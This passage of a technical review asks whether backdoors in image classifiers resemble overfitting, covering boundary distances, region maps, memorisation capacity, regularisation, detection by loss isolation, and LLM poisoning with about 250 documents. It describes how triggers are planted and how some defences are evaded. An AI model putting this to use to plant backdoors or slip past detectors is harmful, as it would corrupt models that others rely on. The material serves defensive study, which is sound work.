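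The tests mostly did no better than guessing at detecting universal perturbations, which make a network misclassify many images but not necessarily into the same class. But they flagged every pattern that Grosse and colleagues obtained by trigger reconstruction, which searches a finished model for a small pattern that sends all images to one class. This included patterns found on clean models, where the statistical significance was equally strong. Low W around images with a pattern shows that the pattern reliably produces one class, whether or not anyone planted it.

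The evidence is also limited to twelve networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained only briefly, were just 63% accurate on clean images. Networks this inaccurate probably have many clean images near their boundaries, which would exaggerate the contrast with triggered ones. The comparison also requires the trigger, or a good guess at it. Grosse and colleagues left open whether an attacker could build a backdoor that works without the smoothness.

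### How far triggered images lie from the boundary

Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on distance in *MDTD*. They trained networks with six kinds of trigger on five sets of images. For each network, they estimated the certified radius, which is the radius of the largest ball around an image within which the predicted class stays the same. They approximated it with Gaussian noise because an exact calculation takes too much computation for networks of this size. The table gives averages over 200 clean and 200 triggered images for four of the six triggers.

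| Image set | Clean images | White square | Blended picture | Watermark | Faint optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.893 | 0.596 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.499 | 0.239 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.893 | 0.269 |

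In 29 of the 30 combinations of trigger and image set, triggered images had the larger average radius. The exception was the faint pattern on traffic signs. The overfitting hypothesis predicts a smaller radius for triggered images. These results cover more data and more kinds of trigger than Grosse and colleagues had.

The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The value 0.893 recurs with almost no spread, so it is probably the largest radius the procedure could return, and the true distances may be greater. The radii of clean CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation three times their average, so most were close to zero, evidently because the noise was strong enough to disrupt the network's predictions. If so, the figures show that triggered images withstand noise that clean images do not, but give only a rough idea of how much farther away the boundary is.

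Tests with random noise measure distance to the boundary only in typical directions, and the boundary could still be close in an unusual one. Rajabi and colleagues built a detector that looks for the smallest deliberately chosen change that alters the prediction. It compares that change with the changes needed for 500 clean images and flags outliers. On CIFAR-10, with one standard search method, it scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for five of the triggers and 0.77 for the white square, where 1 means flagging every triggered image and no clean one. These scores are weaker evidence about distance than they appear, because the detector also flags images that are unusually close to the boundary. Its lowest score was 0.08, for white squares on the flower photographs. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers in the clean sample may be the cause.

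They also partly answered the question that Grosse and colleagues left open. An attacker who knew about the detector could retrain the network to move clean images away from the boundary and triggered ones towards it. This made triggered images harder to detect, but it reduced accuracy on clean images below 50%, so nobody would accept the network. Another way of training might work better for the attacker.

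The three-point example in the previous section does not predict such large distances, because the line with the widest gap is equally far from the poisoned point and the clean ones. A real network seems to give the trigger more weight than is needed to separate the poisoned images. One likely reason is that the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while the evidence for an ordinary class varies between photographs.

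### What changes around clean images

An examiner who does not know the trigger can only look at the area around clean images. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) trained 3,460 networks on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 to see what a backdoor changes there. Roughly half the networks were clean. The others were backdoored with one of 47 trigger patterns or a colour filter, with 15% to 20% of the training images poisoned. The collection included all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. They included a backdoored network only if its accuracy on clean images was close to a clean network's, for example within two percentage points.

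Planting a backdoor could reduce the average distance from clean images to the nearest boundary, and it also created what Edraki and colleagues call a dominant direction. The shortest way to get an image misclassified differs from image to image in a clean network, but in a backdoored one, a small step in the same direction causes misclassification for most images. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues had described. The result is more surprising than it would be for a patch in a fixed corner, because Edraki and colleagues preferred to place their triggers at random positions, so the trigger did not change the same pixels in every image.

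An examiner can use the shared direction to test a network. The examiner finds the changes that push a few clean images across the boundary, estimates the direction those changes have in common, and moves other clean images a small distance in that direction. If an unusually large share of them change class, the network is suspect.

Region maps are another way to examine the decision surface around clean images. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew the plane through three clean images in image space, where every point is a mixture of the three. They submitted a grid of 100 by 100 points on this plane to the classifier and coloured each point by its predicted class. The map extended well beyond the three images. Twenty such maps, from 60 clean images, were enough to examine one network.

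In backdoored networks, the regions belonging to the three images were smaller, and the target class often covered much of the surrounding area. In some networks it covered 80% to 90% of the map, although no point on the plane deliberately contained the trigger. Su and colleagues computed two scores from the map, the share that belongs to the classes of the three images and a form of entropy that depends almost entirely on the size of the largest region. This entropy is about 0.25 nats if a single class covers 80% of the map, compared with 2.30 if ten classes share the map equally.

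They tested the scores on four pairings of image set and network type, each with 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each of seven attacks. Averaged over the attacks, the share of the map separated backdoored from clean networks with an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the other sets. For the plain BadNets patch, the separation was almost perfect on every set. The default poisoning rate was 10%, and detection was weaker at 1%.

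The exceptions help to explain what the maps measure:

- In an all-to-all attack on ten classes, the AUC was 0.75 for the share of the map and 0.42 for the entropy, which is worse than guessing. With ten target classes, no single class takes over the map, but the regions around the clean images still shrink.
- In networks with WaNet, a warping attack, the regions around clean images were larger than in clean networks. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack's training method makes clean images more robust.
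- A blended overlay escaped the entropy score. Their explanation is that blending may not create a shortcut. That is hard to accept, since adding the overlay is itself a step that takes images to the target class. A plane through three clean images may simply not extend far in that direction.

Su and colleagues attribute the large target region to shortcuts, and cite the distances measured by Rajabi and colleagues in support. But much of the map is far from any real photograph, and clean networks behave strangely there too. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew similar maps through images with scrambled pixels and found that almost the whole plane belonged to one class. One clean network classified nearly all such images as birds, while another classified them as frogs or cars. So a clean network also has a default class for unfamiliar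 inputs. A backdoor may make the target class the default, which would enlarge its region on the map without putting it close to clean images.

Region maps also vary between clean networks. Somepalli and colleagues trained the same type of network from different random starting weights and compared the predicted classes across the maps. The predictions matched at about 84% of the points for two ResNet-18s and about 75% for two vision transformers. An examiner therefore needs clean networks of the same type for comparison. Su and colleagues used a threshold of 0.184 for the share of the map on CIFAR-10, but 0.040 on CIFAR-100.

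### Backdoors as orthogonal and linear

Measurements inside the network may explain why a backdoor can strongly affect triggered images while barely affecting clean ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied 14 attacks, mainly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and proposed two measures.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the weights changes the loss fastest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues averaged the gradient over 1,024 clean images, did the same for triggered images, and calculated the angle between the two averages. If they are orthogonal (at 90 degrees), a small training step that improves the network on clean images leaves its loss on triggered images unchanged, so ordinary training does not disturb the backdoor.

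Linearity measures how closely the trained network's response to a change in input follows a linear formula. To test this, researchers picked out the neurons most involved in recognising the trigger, added Gaussian noise to the inputs of this smaller network, and fitted a linear formula to predict the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The score is the R² of the fit, or the share of the variation that the formula accounts for. A score of 1 means the response is perfectly linear.

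| Attack | Clean accuracy after 10 epochs | Attack success after 10 epochs | Angle after 100 epochs | Linearity after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 78% | – | 42° | 0.47 |
| BadNets patch | 71% | 100% | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blended overlay | 78% | 100% | 73° | 1.00 |
| Wave pattern | 75% | 98% | 72° | 0.77 |
| WaNet warp | 82% | 95% | 65° | 0.82 |
| Composite | 82% | 93% | 43° | 0.68 |

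After ten epochs, or passes through the training data, the networks had learned the backdoor almost completely but were still far from their final accuracy of 90% to 94% on clean images. This agrees with Li and Liu's theory that a network learns a strong trigger before the ordinary class features. It conflicts with a simple account of overfitting, in which a network first learns the general patterns and only later fits the exceptions.

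Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also trained a network on poisoned data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for 100 more. The trigger still worked on 100% of test images, and accuracy on clean images rose to 91%. The clean data contained no images with the trigger, so the second stage neither reinforced the backdoor nor strongly penalized it.

Following earlier work, they use a loose standard that treats an angle of about 70 degrees as effectively orthogonal. In a network with millions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 79 degrees still means the gradients overlap noticeably. The linearity score may also be high partly because of how they chose the neurons. A common kind of neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. The trigger makes the chosen neurons strongly active, which puts them in the range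 where they respond linearly to small changes. The clean network's score of 0.47 suggests that the choice of neurons doesn't fully explain the high score, but a high score does not prove the decision boundary is flat.

The angle is a weaker signal when the backdoor depends on the ordinary content of the image. In the composite attack, where the trigger is a combination of ordinary features, the angle is almost the same as the clean network's. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a patch to work on images of only one class, the angle fell to about 50 degrees because the network's output depended on both the patch and the content of the image. Linearity stayed at 0.95 or higher. The poisoning rate made almost no difference to the angle, which was between 78 and 80 degrees whether 1% or 50% of the training images carried a patch.

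The linear classifier is a fairly good model of how a deep network responds to a simple patch or overlay. The trigger adds a nearly constant shift towards the target class, and this shift is largely separate from the features the network uses to recognise ordinary images.

### What an overfitted decision surface looks like

Somepalli and colleagues measured the contorted boundaries that people usually associate with overfitting, using networks without backdoors. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with widths ranging from 1 (very narrow) to 64 (standard). In one series, they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels. For each network, they drew region maps through 1,000 sets of three images and counted the connected regions on each map. They call the average count the fragmentation score.

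With the wrong labels, fragmentation peaked sharply at a width of about 10, where test error was also highest. This is near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a network is just large enough to fit its training set. A network this size can fit most of the wrong labels only by bending the boundary in ways that do not generalize to new images, and the maps break up into many small regions. Two networks of this width with different random starting points also had regions in different places. Without wrong labels, the peak was smaller and came at a width of about 7.

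Beyond the threshold, the regions became smoother again and test error fell. Mislabelled images had the wrong class but lay very close to the boundary at width 10, whereas at width 64 they were in the middle of their own regions. Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in random directions for 5,000 images. Beyond the threshold, that distance grew with width, even for the mislabelled images.

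This weakens one step in the argument of Grosse and colleagues, who took low W around triggered images as evidence against overfitting. A wide network may also put a smooth region around an image whose wrong label it has memorised, and noise around that image might then produce a low W too. Smoothness rules out a small region that noise can easily leave, but it does not rule out memorisation. The attack success rate on new images is still the stronger evidence against memorisation.

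The standard ResNet-18 is well past the threshold, and many backdoor experiments use it or a network of similar size. Ordinary networks of that size also have smooth regions, so the lack of fragmentation in these experiments is not specific to backdoors. A backdoored network near the threshold could have a fragmented surface, and an examiner would then find signs of overfitting alongside the backdoor.

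### A wide region one step away

Clean images in a backdoored network are a short step from the target class, but adding random noise to them does not reveal this. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step usually moves an image much less toward the decision boundary than a step of the same length chosen to cross it. Triggered images, by contrast, are unusually far from the boundary.

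In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, a trigger might turn a dark 3 by 3 pixel square white. This changes nine pixels by 1 each, so it moves the image a distance of √9, or 3. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves the image nearly as far, about 2.8. But the noise is spread over 784 independent directions, and its component along the trigger's direction is usually less than 0.2. If half the trigger's strength is enough to activate the backdoor, as with the patches that Lin and colleagues tested, the decision boundary is 1.5 away in that direction, or 15 times the noise's standard deviation. Such noise will practically never activate the backdoor in a clean image by imitating the trigger, or deactivate it in a triggered image by cancelling the trigger.

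W on clean images can be the same for a backdoored network as for an ordinary one because the backdoor brings the boundary closer in one direction out of 784, and random noise rarely goes far in that direction. Edraki and colleagues' method can find the direction because it searches for it instead of sampling at random.

W falls when the trigger is present because clean images are also close to ordinary boundaries, such as the one between a four and a nine, and noise can push an ambiguous four across that boundary. The trigger adds a large, nearly constant amount to the target class's score, so the small difference between the scores for four and nine no longer affects the prediction. Noise would have to overcome the target class's whole lead to change the prediction, so the region around triggered images is wide in most directions.

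Edraki and colleagues trained their networks with 15% to 20% of the labels deliberately wrong, similar to the 20% that Somepalli and colleagues used for their noisy networks. But only the random labels in the noisy networks require learning a separate exception for each mislabeled image, and near the interpolation threshold these exceptions come with a fragmented decision surface.

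## Whether a backdoor needs spare capacity

A network that responds to a trigger and still classifies ordinary images correctly has learned more than its task required, as has a network that fits random labels. Both seem to use capacity that the intended task leaves free, so a network with no spare capacity should be unable to do either. This is the best argument that the two behaviors have a common cause.

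In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) supported the idea of spare capacity with some evidence. In a backdoored face-recognition network, some neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, were almost inactive on clean photographs but active when the face wore the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses. The researchers then removed neurons from one late layer of three backdoored networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The attack success rate dropped sharply once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original.

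Those networks clearly had spare capacity. But Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the clean and the backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, and it evaded the pruning. A backdoor therefore doesn't need idle neurons, and if it needs spare capacity, the term must mean something other than idle neurons.

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave the term a precise meaning. Their setting has two classes, +1 and −1, and a true classifier h\* that labels every clean image correctly. The learner has a fixed family H of classifiers, which includes h\*, and picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attack is the usual one, with a target class t and a trigger. They call the trigger a patch, and it may be any change to an image that leaves its true class the same. They also require that some classifier in H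 fits the whole poisoned training set without error.

Memorisation capacity is the number of extra things the family can learn on top of h\*. Take k sets of images, X₁ to X_k, that do not overlap. The family can memorise them if, for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, it contains a classifier ĥ with

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and

Pr[ĥ(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 for clean images x.

The capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. The second condition means that clean images must almost never fall in a set that ĥ labels differently from h\*. This differs from memorisation as Feldman and Zhang define it, which concerns single training examples.

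Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible if and only if the family of classifiers can memorise at least one set of patched images. If it can memorise k such sets, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

The capacity can be large even for linear classifiers. If clean images vary in only s of their d dimensions, it is at least d − s. Suppose that 60 of the 784 pixels in a digit image are dark in every clean image. The capacity is then at least 60. To build a backdoor, take the true classifier's score v\*(x) and add one term for the brightness v_j(x) of an unused pixel:

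ĥ(x) = sign(v\*(x) + t·c·v_j(x))

On clean images the new term is zero, so the classifier's output doesn't change. If c is large enough, every image with that pixel lit is assigned to class t. The backdoor with three points also has this form, with x₂ as the unused pixel.

The opposite case occurs with linear classifiers whose boundary passes through a fixed point, when clean images fill a solid convex region of image space. A trigger then cannot move an image to a place without clean images. Tilting the boundary by any amount would misclassify some clean images, so the capacity is zero.

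This example also shows a limit of the theorem, whose definition of spare capacity allows no loss of clean accuracy, while a real attacker will accept a small one. The noisy images in the model of Flynn and colleagues reach every part of the space, so linear classifiers have no spare capacity under this definition, yet they learn the backdoor with only a small loss of accuracy. The theorem therefore proves that a backdoor needs spare capacity if it causes no loss of clean accuracy. A backdoor that causes a small loss may not need it.

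Spare capacity can also take the form that people associate with overfitting. Suppose an image is a single brightness between 0 and 1, and the class may switch several times as brightness increases. If the true classifier switches four times and the family allows ten switches, the capacity is at least three, because each extra pair of switches can cut out a small island of the other class. A classifier could use such an island for a backdoor or to overfit a training image. The theorem covers both islands and unused directions, so it doesn't determine which of them training produces.

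Manoj and Blum then asked whether a learner has to find the poisoned images to be safe from them. They proved that a method that removes enough of the poisoned images can be turned into one that learns a classifier resistant to every possible patch, and vice versa. They assumed that the learner knows which patches are possible and that poisoned images make up at most a sixth of the training set for one direction of the proof and a third for the other.

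The same assumptions make detection possible through adversarial training, in which the learner trains against the worst patch for each image. With enough data, this produces either a resistant classifier or a loss so high that the learner should reject the training set. In a trial on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images. Poisoning shows up here as a failure to fit the training data, the opposite of what an overfitting check looks for. Manoj and Blum note that their results do not automatically extend to deep networks, because the proofs rely on the VC dimension, a measure of complexity that does not explain how deep networks generalise.

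### Backdoor learning curves

The main experimental case for a link with complexity comes from Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. Grosse had earlier led the work that found smooth surroundings around triggered images. In this study, the researchers added the poisoned images gradually, by giving them a weight β in the training loss:

L(clean images) + β·L(poisoned images) + λ‖w‖²

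At β = 0 the poisoned images have no effect, and at β = 1 they count in full. The last term is regularisation, which penalises large weights w with strength λ. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, scored against the attacker's labels, as β rises. The faster the loss falls, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

The slope of the curve at β = 0 is

dL/dβ = −g_test · K⁻¹ · g_poison

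where g_poison and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the poisoned training images and on the triggered test images, and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This adds up the influence of every poisoned image on every triggered test image, that is, how much the test loss would change if the training image counted slightly more. Regularisation adds curvature to K in every direction. All else being equal, that shrinks K⁻¹ and flattens the curve. Cinà and colleagues rescaled the slope to lie between −1 and 1, where 1 means the fastest learning and 0 means none.

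The experiments used three pairs of classes: the digits seven and one, aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. Each pair had 1,500 training and 500 test images. Three kinds of linear classifier and one classifier with a curved boundary were trained. For the photographs, the classifiers worked on features from a pretrained network. Each class had its own trigger, since a linear classifier cannot use a single trigger to swap two classes.

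The curves fell faster when poisoned images made up 10% or 20% of the training set than when they made up 1%. They also fell faster with larger or more visible triggers and with weaker regularisation. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean test images while the backdoor mostly failed. For the curved classifier, these settings combined strong regularisation with a kernel parameter that keeps the boundary smooth. Fewer such settings remained when the researchers doubled the width of the trigger, from 3 to 6 pixels on the digits. (One sentence in the paper places the safe region for linear classifiers at weak regularisation. That contradicts the paper's own conclusion and is probably a slip.)

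Cinà and colleagues concluded that a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, unless it is already complex. For linear classifiers, they measured complexity by the length of the weight vector, which grew as β rose. It also grows in the three-point example, where the weights go from (1, 0), with length 1, to (1, 2/a), with length √(1 + 4/a²). The new length is 1.20 for a trigger of strength a = 3 and 1.02 for a = 10. If regularisation keeps the length below 1.1, the classifier can give all three points their full scores with the stronger trigger but not with the weaker one. When there are few poisoned images, the clean images then determine the outcome. This would explain the safe region, and why it shrinks as triggers get larger. "More complex" here means only that the weights are larger, since the boundary stays straight throughout.

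They also fine-tuned two deep networks on all ten Imagenette classes, with a trigger that sends each class to the next:

| Network | Poisoning rate | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 5% | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
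| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network and the longer training both made the attack more successful, as the spare-capacity view predicts, and both also raised accuracy on clean test images. Cinà and colleagues describe longer training as leading to overfitting, but overfitting should have lowered that accuracy.

The learning slope was of little use for the deep networks. The estimate closest to β = 0 was 0.9955 for both the ResNet-18 in the first row, where the attack succeeded 42% of the time, and the one in the fifth row, where it succeeded 88% of the time. Computing the slope also requires triggered images, so it suits someone designing a classifier rather than someone examining a suspect one.

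### Regularisation and clean retraining

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) directly tested regularisation on deep networks in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. Their main experiment consisted of 180 training runs across three pretrained networks, two image sets (CIFAR-10 and 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower) and four triggers, with each class in turn as the target. They replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images, which came to about 2% of the flower training set. The average attack success rate ranged from 6% to 90%, depending on the network, the images and the trigger.

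Accuracy on clean held-out images barely changed with the attack's success rate. For one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92% or 93% with all four triggers, while the attack success rates were 74%, 63%, 53% and 6%.

Truong and colleagues tested regularisation on ResNet-50, using the flower photographs and a small black square as the trigger. They trained 50 networks without regularisation and 50 with each of four methods. The soft nearest neighbour loss reduced the average attack success rate the most, from 82% to 51%, though the results varied widely between runs. This loss penalises a network when images with different labels lie close together in feature space. Two other methods, a penalty on large scores and one that groups each class's features, reduced the rate by less. Manifold Mixup, which trains on blends of two images' features and labels, did not reduce it.

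Accuracy on clean held-out images dropped slightly with the three methods that weakened the backdoor. If these methods had worked by reducing overfitting, accuracy should have risen as the attack success rate fell. The drop is easier to explain if regularisation made everything harder for the network to learn, especially the trigger, which appeared in few training images.

Truong and colleagues also retrained the poisoned networks for a few epochs on a separate clean set. For the black square on flower photographs, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 8% in one network and from 65% to 18% in another. That 18% was the highest rate remaining in any of the 24 combinations of network, image set and trigger. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 2 points. Retraining did not change the networks' size, so they had the same capacity with the backdoor as without it.

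Clean retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor, however. It sometimes failed against patterns that covered the whole image at high opacity. In the experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, a patch still worked on every test image after 100 epochs of clean training. Truong and colleagues started from pretrained networks in which the attack had often only partly succeeded, which may explain some of the difference.

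### An extra rule or an overfitted one

Learning any additional rule takes capacity, so a backdoor may need capacity without being a form of overfitting. A digit classifier would need more capacity if it also had to recognise letters, but learning the letters would not be overfitting. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* describes Manoj and Blum's result similarly, as the ability to learn more tasks than the benign one.

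If a backdoor is an extra rule, it needs about the same capacity however many images illustrate it. In Manoj and Blum's construction, for example, it needs one additional term whether the attacker poisons ten images or ten thousand. If a backdoor is a set of separate exceptions, it needs more capacity as their number grows.

A direct test would therefore use two copies of a training set. In one, the researcher adds a trigger to N images and relabels them, and in the other relabels N random images without adding a trigger. The researcher then finds the smallest network that fits each copy, and repeats this for larger N. If the backdoor is a rule, the network for the triggered copy should hardly grow, while the network for the other copy should keep growing. If the backdoor is overfitting, both should grow. None of the experiments above made this comparison, but one result from Truong and colleagues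 suggests that a backdoor is a rule. With the same number of poisoned images, the attack on one CIFAR-10 network succeeded 73% of the time when the images came from all the other classes, and 27% when they came from a single class. Variety should not help a network that stores each poisoned image separately, but it helps a network learn a rule because the trigger is then the only thing the images have in common.

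A backdoor's success depends on how a network learns as well as on its capacity. Seddik and Seddik compared a neuron with fixed features to one that learns a feature from the training data. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to fool the first neuron but only about 3.2 times stronger to fool the second. In simulated data with the statistics of handwritten threes and eights, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 15% of the time with fixed features and 97% with a learned one. The second neuron has an extra term in its formula, so this comparison partly reflects capacity. But the researchers found the same pattern when they trained a network of constant size in two ways, one of which left its features nearly unchanged.

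Newer work on large language models comes closer to separating the effect of capacity from that of the amount of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on poisoned data, so that a trigger phrase would make them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

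The larger models also had proportionally more text to learn from, about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each weight, so this result alone is weak evidence about spare capacity. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor was about as strong each time, although the capacity per document differed by a factor of four. This partly fits Manoj and Blum's earlier theory, in which the number of poisoned examples that suffices does not depend on the amount of clean data. However, that number grows with the complexity of the family of classifiers, whereas the number that Souly and colleagues needed did not grow with model size.

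*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger language models are more susceptible to poisoning on average, but that the Gemma-2 models probably show the opposite trend. Unused capacity alone would not explain the Gemma-2 trend, because it should not make a larger version of the same model harder to poison.

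## What standard overfitting checks report on a poisoned model

An engineer who suspects overfitting usually starts by comparing accuracy on training and test images, which takes minutes, and runs slower checks if the result is unclear. An examiner can run the same checks on a poisoned classifier, but most need the training set and several need a new training run.

### The accuracy gap

Overfitting widens the gap between training and test accuracy, to about 90 points in the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

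Now suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of 50,000 training images, or 0.5%. Training accuracy is then

0.995 × (accuracy on unaltered images) + 0.005 × (accuracy on poisoned images)

where a poisoned image counts as correct if it receives the attacker's label. A network that learns all the poisoned images and one that learns none of them differ by only 0.5 points. The realistic effect is much smaller. If a network gets 98% of the unaltered images right and 100% of the poisoned ones, its training accuracy is 98.01% instead of 98%. With 10,000 test images and 90% accuracy, chance alone moves the measured test accuracy by about 0.3 points.

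Test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the test images don't carry the trigger. An examiner might instead hold out part of the suspect training set. Some of those images would carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and a backdoored network would predict that label, which would count as correct. The network generalizes to new data from the same source, so by the usual definition it has not overfitted. The backdoor shows up only on triggered images with correct labels, and the examiner needs the trigger to make those.

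In some published results, backdoored networks are less accurate on clean images. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten different attacks, poisoning 10% of the images. Accuracy on clean test images averaged 83.6%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. If both fitted their training images equally well, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 5 points wider for the backdoored networks.

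The poison may not have caused this loss of clean accuracy. With a plain patch, cutting the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% raised clean accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.6%, recovering almost none of the loss. Li, Koren and colleagues trained the backdoored networks without augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images) because it weakens triggers. They may have trained the clean network with it, and augmentation usually raises test accuracy. An examiner comparing two networks needs to know that they differ only in the poison.

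### Which images the network learns first

Engineers can look for wrong labels by recording the loss of every training image after each epoch. A network first learns patterns that many images share. A frog labelled "truck" contradicts those patterns, so its loss tends to stay high until the network fits it as an exception. Images whose loss falls late may therefore be mislabelled.

Poisoned images also have wrong labels, but the network often learns them early. Li, Koren and colleagues compared the average loss on clean and poisoned images for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in every case, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster when they poisoned more images. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) describes the same contrast for text models, which took more epochs to memorise sequences with random changes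 than to learn sequences with a trigger.

The difference comes from what the images have in common. Each training image pushes the weights in some direction. If 250 poisoned images all push in the same direction, their combined push is 250 times that of one image. If 250 mislabelled images push in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 16 (√250) times that of one image, and correctly labelled images of the same kind counteract each mislabelled one.

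*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, measured how closely the gradients of different images agree for an overlay trigger on CIFAR-10. It divided the square of the average gradient by the variance between images. This ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, especially in the early epochs. The paper attributes the difference to the poisoned images all having the same label, while the clean ones have ten. That may be part of the reason, but if it were the main one, clean images of a single class should agree almost as well. The comparison does not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the trigger.

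A network forgets an image if it classifies the image correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, counted these events in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. The network never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned images. When they added more poisoned images, the number never forgotten grew in proportion, but the number forgotten more than once hardly grew. This suggests that the network learned a rule with a limited set of difficult cases. If it had learned each poisoned image as a separate exception, the number of difficult cases would have grown too.

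Early learning is not a dependable sign of poisoning, though. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss fell more slowly on images with a plain BadNets patch than on clean images, although the trained network responded to the trigger very reliably. Augmentation is the likely reason, because it can crop or move a small patch. Li, Koren and colleagues had switched off augmentation, which most engineers use. Even in their experiments, the loss fell more slowly for a faint wave pattern and for two attacks that work through the network's features.

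An average difference also does not identify individual images. Li, Koren and colleagues trained on a set in which 10% of the images carried a patch, then picked out the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. A random selection would be 10% poisoned on average.

| Image set | Poisoned share of the 1% with the lowest loss, ordinary training | The same, with a loss floor |
|---|---|---|
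| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet (12 classes) | 21% | 100% |

By epoch 20, the network had also learned many of the clean images, so their losses overlapped with those of the poisoned ones. The loss floor prevents this. Training lowers an image's loss ℓ as usual when it is above a threshold γ, but raises it when it is below γ, by minimising sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ. Li, Koren and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the labelled class. The clean images' losses stay near γ, while the poisoned images' losses, which fall much faster, drop below it.

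After isolating likely poisoned images, Anti-Backdoor Learning trains normally for 60 epochs, then spends the last 20 raising the loss on the isolated images so that the network unlearns the trigger. Across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The highest remaining rate was 29.8%, for an attack that mixes ordinary features. Flooding, which reduces overfitting by stopping the average training loss from reaching zero, isolated the poisoned images nearly as well. It helps by keeping the loss on clean images from falling as low as the loss on poisoned ones, so its success does not show that the network had overfitted the poisoned images.

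The method always isolates 1% of the images, whether or not anyone has poisoned the set. In a clean set, these would be the easiest images, so an examiner has to look at them and judge whether they share a label and a pattern that doesn't belong there. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three later defences that refine the isolation step, one of them by gradually reducing false alarms. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), at a low poisoning rate of 1%, a patch or an overlay is still hard to distinguish from some easily learned ordinary content, and a defence that blocks either one also loses some clean accuracy.

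### Memorisation scores

Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score compares how often models give an image its training label when trained with and without that image. An isolated mislabelled image should score close to 1. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports a related score for networks trained with 10% of the labels made wrong. The mislabelled examples had uniformly high scores in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers, but their scores were more spread out in networks without it.

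For a poisoned image, the training label is the attacker's. If one of 250 poisoned images is left out, it becomes a new triggered image for a network trained on the other 249. The probability that it still receives the attacker's label is then roughly the attack success rate, so

memorisation score ≈ (share of poisoned training images fitted) − (attack success rate)

The table applies this to four cases, assuming that the network fits all its training images and, for the mislabelled image, that a network with 95% accuracy spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes.

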